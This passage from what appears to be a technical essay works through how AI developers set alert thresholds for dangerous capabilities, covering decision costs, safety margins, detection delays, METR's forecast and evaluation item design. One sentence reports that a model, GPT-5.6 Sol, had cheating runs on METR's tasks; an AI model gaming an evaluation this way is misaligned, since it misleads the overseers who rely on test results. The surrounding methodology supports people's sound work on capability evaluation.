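A developer can calculate what an uncertain threshold means for a decision. Suppose a model's estimated ability is 1.0, with a standard error s of 0.2. The developer's best guess is that the threshold is at m = 1.5, but that guess has a standard deviation t of 0.6. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, the difference between the model's ability and the threshold has a standard deviation of √(s² + t²). The chance that the model is above the threshold is then

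Φ((estimate − m) / √(s² + t²)) = Φ(−0.5 / 0.632) = 21%

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. If a perfect test confirmed the estimate of 1.0, the chance would be Φ(−0.5/0.6), or 20%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the threshold, and testing the model for longer cannot reduce it.

Whether a 21% chance justifies safeguards depends on how bad each error would be. Suppose a miss (releasing a dangerous model without safeguards) is ten times as bad as a false alarm (applying safeguards to a harmless one). If p is the chance that the model is above the threshold, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 10p without safeguards and 1 − p with them. Safeguards give the lower expected loss when p is more than 1/11, or about 9%, so at 21% the developer should apply them. Leaving them off would make sense only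 if the developer judged a miss to be less than 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

A policy that requires safeguards unless the developer can rule out the capability implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If ruling it out means being 95% confident that the capability is absent, the developer acts whenever the chance that it is present is above 5%, which is the right policy if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer that adopts such a policy without stating a confidence level does not specify this ratio.

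The table shows what the developer in the example would gain from learning either quantity exactly.

| What the developer learns | Chance that it reverses the decision to act | Expected cost, where a false alarm costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | | 0.79 |
| The model's exact ability | 7% | 0.77 |
| The threshold's exact position | 65% | 0.19 |

Partial knowledge of a threshold's position is useful, even though nobody can know that position exactly. If a human trial halved t to 0.3 and left the best guess at 1.5, the chance that the model is past the threshold would fall to 8%, and the developer could release it without the safeguards. If the trial also moved the best guess to 1.2, the chance would instead rise to 29%, making the case for safeguards stronger than before the trial. In this example, a developer who can afford either a hundred more test items or a better study of the threshold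 should choose the study.

The value of t is a judgement. Disagreement among a panel of judges gives a starting point, but t should be larger than the standard error of the panel's average because the judges may share the same mistaken view of how an attack would work.

### How wide the margin should be

The calculation also shows where to put an alert threshold. A chance of 1/11 corresponds to an estimate 1.335 standard deviations below the best guess for the threshold. With s = 0.2 and t = 0.6, that is 0.84 units. Two more allowances have to come on top, for incomplete elicitation and for progress before the next assessment. Both work in one direction only, so a cautious developer adds them in full:

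alert threshold = m − 1.335 × √(s² + t²) − elicitation shortfall − progress before the next assessment

The earlier worked example had an elicitation shortfall of half a unit. The allowance for progress uses METR's measured doubling time of 3.6 months, at which time horizons grow about 3.2-fold in six months. With the slope of 0.6 found for Claude Opus 4.6, that growth raises the log odds of passing a task by about 0.7, equivalent to 0.46 units on items with a discrimination of 1.5. The total margin is then about 1.8 units, which puts the alert threshold at −0.3.

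The developer can narrow the margin in several ways, but a better test is the least effective of them.

| Change | Reduction in the margin |
|---|---|
| A perfect test (s = 0) | 0.04 |
| Better elicitation, with a shortfall of at most 0.2 | 0.30 |
| An assessment every two months instead of every six | 0.31 |
| Half the uncertainty about the threshold (t = 0.3) | 0.36 |

The time in the formula has to run until safeguards are in place. If they take three months to build after an alert, the developer needs another 0.23 units.

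The elicitation allowance should depend on who might use the model. Google notes that outsiders may put far more effort into getting dangerous help from a model than Google's evaluators do, which calls for caution. But it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google to use its models for AI research. For the AI research threshold, it therefore also looks at how much the models speed up its own work, which leaves less hidden capability to allow for.

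### Tests that notice too late

The formula assumes that the tests give an unbiased estimate of ability once the developer has allowed for elicitation. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) makes a less favourable assumption. In its mathematical model, evaluators have tests for various levels of danger and report the highest level that a system demonstrates. A system always fails tests above its true level and sometimes fails tests below it, so the reported level is never too high and usually too low.

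The sensitivity r(y) describes how likely the tests are to detect capability around the danger level y. If a system's true level is y_t, the chance that the tests show it to be above a threshold y* is

1 − exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from y* to y_t

At the moment a system crosses the threshold, the integral and the chance of detecting the crossing are both zero. Suppose the sensitivity is 2 per unit at every level. A system half a unit past the threshold then has a 63% chance of being detected, and a system 1.5 units past it has a 95% chance. On average, the reported level is half a unit below the true one.

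This gives another way to size the margin. The alert threshold should be low enough that the tests will probably have detected that a system crossed it by the time the system reaches the critical level. The chance of detection with a margin of w units is 1 − exp(−rw), so 95% confidence requires a margin of 3/r, or 1.5 units in the example. With a margin of only half a unit, a system would reach the critical level without triggering the alert 37% of the time. Doubling the sensitivity of the tests between the two lines halves the required margin.

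Gaps in difficulty between tests do the most harm, because the reported level stays the same while the system's capability rises through the whole gap. Bova and colleagues advise evaluators who are building a set of tests to divide their effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. The first kind tracks steady progress, and the second limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed if progress is faster than expected.

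They attribute late detection to uncertainty about the pace of progress and to competition between developers. Competition can leave too little money for building tests and can stop developers from acting on a good estimate. But the model treats danger as a single dimension, and its sensitivities would be hard to measure. It is more useful for comparing ways to distribute tests than for predicting how late a particular developer would be.

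### METR's six-month forecast

METR derived an explicit upper limit from expected progress when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It asked whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous within six months, either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or by surviving and acquiring resources on their own.

METR resampled its test data many times. From each sample, it estimated the model's time horizon and how fast OpenAI's horizons had grown over the preceding years, then projected the horizon forward. It dated the model two months before its release, because OpenAI might already have been using a similar model internally. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the model's measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

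METR believed that most reasonable versions of the projection would stay under 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either danger. It based the second belief on experience with earlier models. AI agents usually did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, and developers who used them were often less productive than the benchmark scores suggested. A tenfold speed-up would also leave people almost no time to check the AI's work.

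In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours under METR's standard rule, which was within the forecast for April. Excluding its cheating runs raised the estimate to 71 hours, far outside the forecast. The forecast was based on METR's first set of tasks, and switching to the second set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The same increase would turn 13 hours 25 minutes into about 21 hours, so a limit in hours needs a separate allowance for changes to the test.

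METR's tasks could not have confirmed that a model was near the 20-hour line either. To find the longest horizon the tasks could measure, METR constructed a composite agent that matched the best real agent on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks METR had identified as faulty. METR calls even these figures strongly biased upwards, because the composite uses the luckiest agent's result on every task.

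The forecast also assumed that neither a breakthrough nor an unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend. OpenAI gave relevant assurances, including that the results fitted the trend expected from its growth in training compute, but METR had not verified them. A 97.5th percentile allows for considerable statistical error, but not for the chance of such a break.

### Where to put the items

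An alert threshold has a known position because the developer chooses it. Items for detecting a crossing therefore belong at the alert threshold, even if nobody knows where the critical level is. If the alert threshold is −0.3 and each item has a discrimination of 1.5, a model at the threshold passes an item of difficulty 1.5 only 6% of the time. Forty such items give a standard error of 0.43 for that model's ability, compared with 0.21 for forty items of difficulty −0.3.

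Once a model has crossed the alert threshold, the developer has to work out how close it is to the critical level, and this takes a second set of items. In the example, the plausible range for the critical level, two standard deviations either side of the best guess, runs from 0.3 to 2.7. An obvious approach is to choose the items that provide the most information on average over that range. *Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems* (2026) gives the formula for the average information of a test:

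R = ∫ [ΣI(θ)] π(θ) dθ

There, π(θ) is the distribution of the test-takers' abilities. The designer of a threshold test can replace it with the distribution of the threshold's possible positions.

This average is a sum over items, so the value of each item doesn't depend on which others are in the test. If all items have the same discrimination, the best difficulty for every item, from the first to the fortieth, is 1.5, the middle of the distribution. The drawback is that maximizing average information produces the same test as if the developer knew exactly where the threshold was.

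Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller (2026), in *Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms*, show that a test with more average information can also have a larger average standard error. In their example, abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the designer chooses five of seven items, all with a discrimination of 2.5. Five of the items have difficulties close to 0, one is at −2 and one is at 2. The five central items have an average information of 4.07 and an average standard error of 0.77. Replacing two of them with the easy and the hard item lowers the average information to 2.87, but also lowers the average standard error to 0.64.

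This is because extra information reduces the standard error most where there was little information to begin with. Raising the information from 1 to 2 reduces the standard error from 1 to 0.71, while raising it from 20 to 21 reduces the error only from 0.224 to 0.218.

The difference also appeared in real data. Sigfrid and colleagues used answers to 34 questions about movement symptoms from 4,283 people, most of whom had Parkinson's disease or risk factors for it. Compared with choosing five questions at random, choosing the five with the highest average information reduced the average error by 14%, while choosing five to directly minimize the average error reduced it by 26%. The second method starts with any five questions, replaces one at a time whenever a swap lowers the error, and stops when no swap helps. The gain shrinks as the test gets longer.

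A cautious designer might instead choose items that minimize the largest standard error anywhere in the range. The table compares this approach with the others for forty items with a discrimination of 3, when the critical level has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Difficulties of the forty items | Average information | Average standard error | Largest standard error from 0.3 to 2.7 |
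|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1.5 | 58 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Evenly spaced from 0.3 to 2.7 | 42 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 14 at 0.4, 12 at 1.5, 14 at 2.6 | 34 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The concentrated test has by far the most information on average, but its average error is no smaller than the evenly spaced test's, and its largest error is much larger. Even spacing is a good choice here. Moving more items to the ends makes sense if the developer doesn't trust its own distribution for the threshold and wants protection wherever the threshold lies. With a discrimination of 1.5, each item is informative over a wider range, and the three tests have almost the same largest error, between 0.28 and 0.30.

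All of these errors are small compared with the threshold's standard deviation of 0.6, so the choice of test would rarely change today's decision. But the choice matters later if a human trial shows that the critical level is close to 2.7. The developer could then reuse the results of an evenly spaced test. A concentrated test would have measured models near that level poorly, so the developer might have to test them again.

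A designer comparing existing tests needs a score for how well each one measures ability within a given range. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) introduce such a score in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* for ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which language models write, check and repair logical proofs. They fitted the two-parameter model to the language models' results, averaged the information from each task's items over a chosen band of ability, and normalized it so that tasks can be compared. A task can therefore score well for separating strong language models but badly for separating weak ones.

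Without guessing, the average over a band has a simple form. An item's information equals its discrimination times the slope of its curve, so its average information between abilities L and U is

a × [P(U) − P(L)] / (U − L)

An item contributes more when its pass rate rises more across the band. For the band from 0.3 to 2.7, an item with a discrimination of 1.5 scores 0.45 if its difficulty is in the middle, 0.30 if it is at either end, and 0.14 if it is two units above the middle. But the score is an average, so it can be high even when part of the band is poorly covered.

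*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) rescales a benchmark's item difficulties to run from 0 to 1, then reports the largest gap between neighbouring items and how far the difficulties are from an even spread. The rescaling uses the benchmark's own easiest and hardest items, so a benchmark could look evenly spread and still have no items near the threshold. An evaluation designer should instead measure gaps across the full range where the threshold could plausibly lie. The paper's difficulties were estimated from only 12 models, and an apparent gap can come from errors in the estimates.

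### The cost of acting early

A wide margin triggers safeguards long before most models need them. In the example, a model whose estimate puts it at the 9% line is harmless ten times out of eleven. The full margin of 1.8 units equals almost two years of progress at METR's recent pace. If the threshold were actually at 1.5 and elicitation were complete, the developer would spend that time dealing with a danger that no model yet posed.

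Safeguards during that time have drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate research, security controls slow development, and restricted access keeps the model from people who would benefit from it. In cybersecurity, these people include defenders, who OpenAI argues should be able to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. A developer that acts alone may also lose customers to competitors without preventing much harm. Google accepts part of this argument. It considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, since one more model with a dangerous capability adds less risk if that capability is already widely available.

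An alert can first trigger a closer assessment, which costs far less than restricting a product. The developer can then add safeguards in steps, as Google intends to do with its tracked levels. Releasing Argon to trusted defenders first also kept the model available to the people with the most urgent legitimate need for it. Reducing the harm from a false alarm justifies more caution. If staged access halves that harm while the harm from a miss stays the same, the developer should act at a chance of 5% instead of 9%.

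Another reply is that safeguards started late may be impossible to finish in time. A developer can remove a filter within days if later evidence shows that a model is safe, but it cannot recall stolen model weights. This argument is strongest for security against theft and weaker for filters, so a developer could use a wide margin for security and a narrower one for filters.

The argument based on competition is harder to answer, because each developer can cite the others' inaction. Google writes that some safeguards reduce society's risk only if all the relevant developers adopt them. A shared alert threshold, or a legal one, would remove much of the disadvantage of acting first, but it would require a common test and agreement on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

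Repeated false alarms can also tempt a developer to raise the line. To limit this, the developer can record the cost ratio, the assumed position of the threshold and each allowance in the margin before it tests a model. If it later raises the line, outsiders can see which number changed and ask what evidence prompted the change. New results from a human trial would be a good reason to revise the threshold's assumed position, but a new model crossing the line would not.
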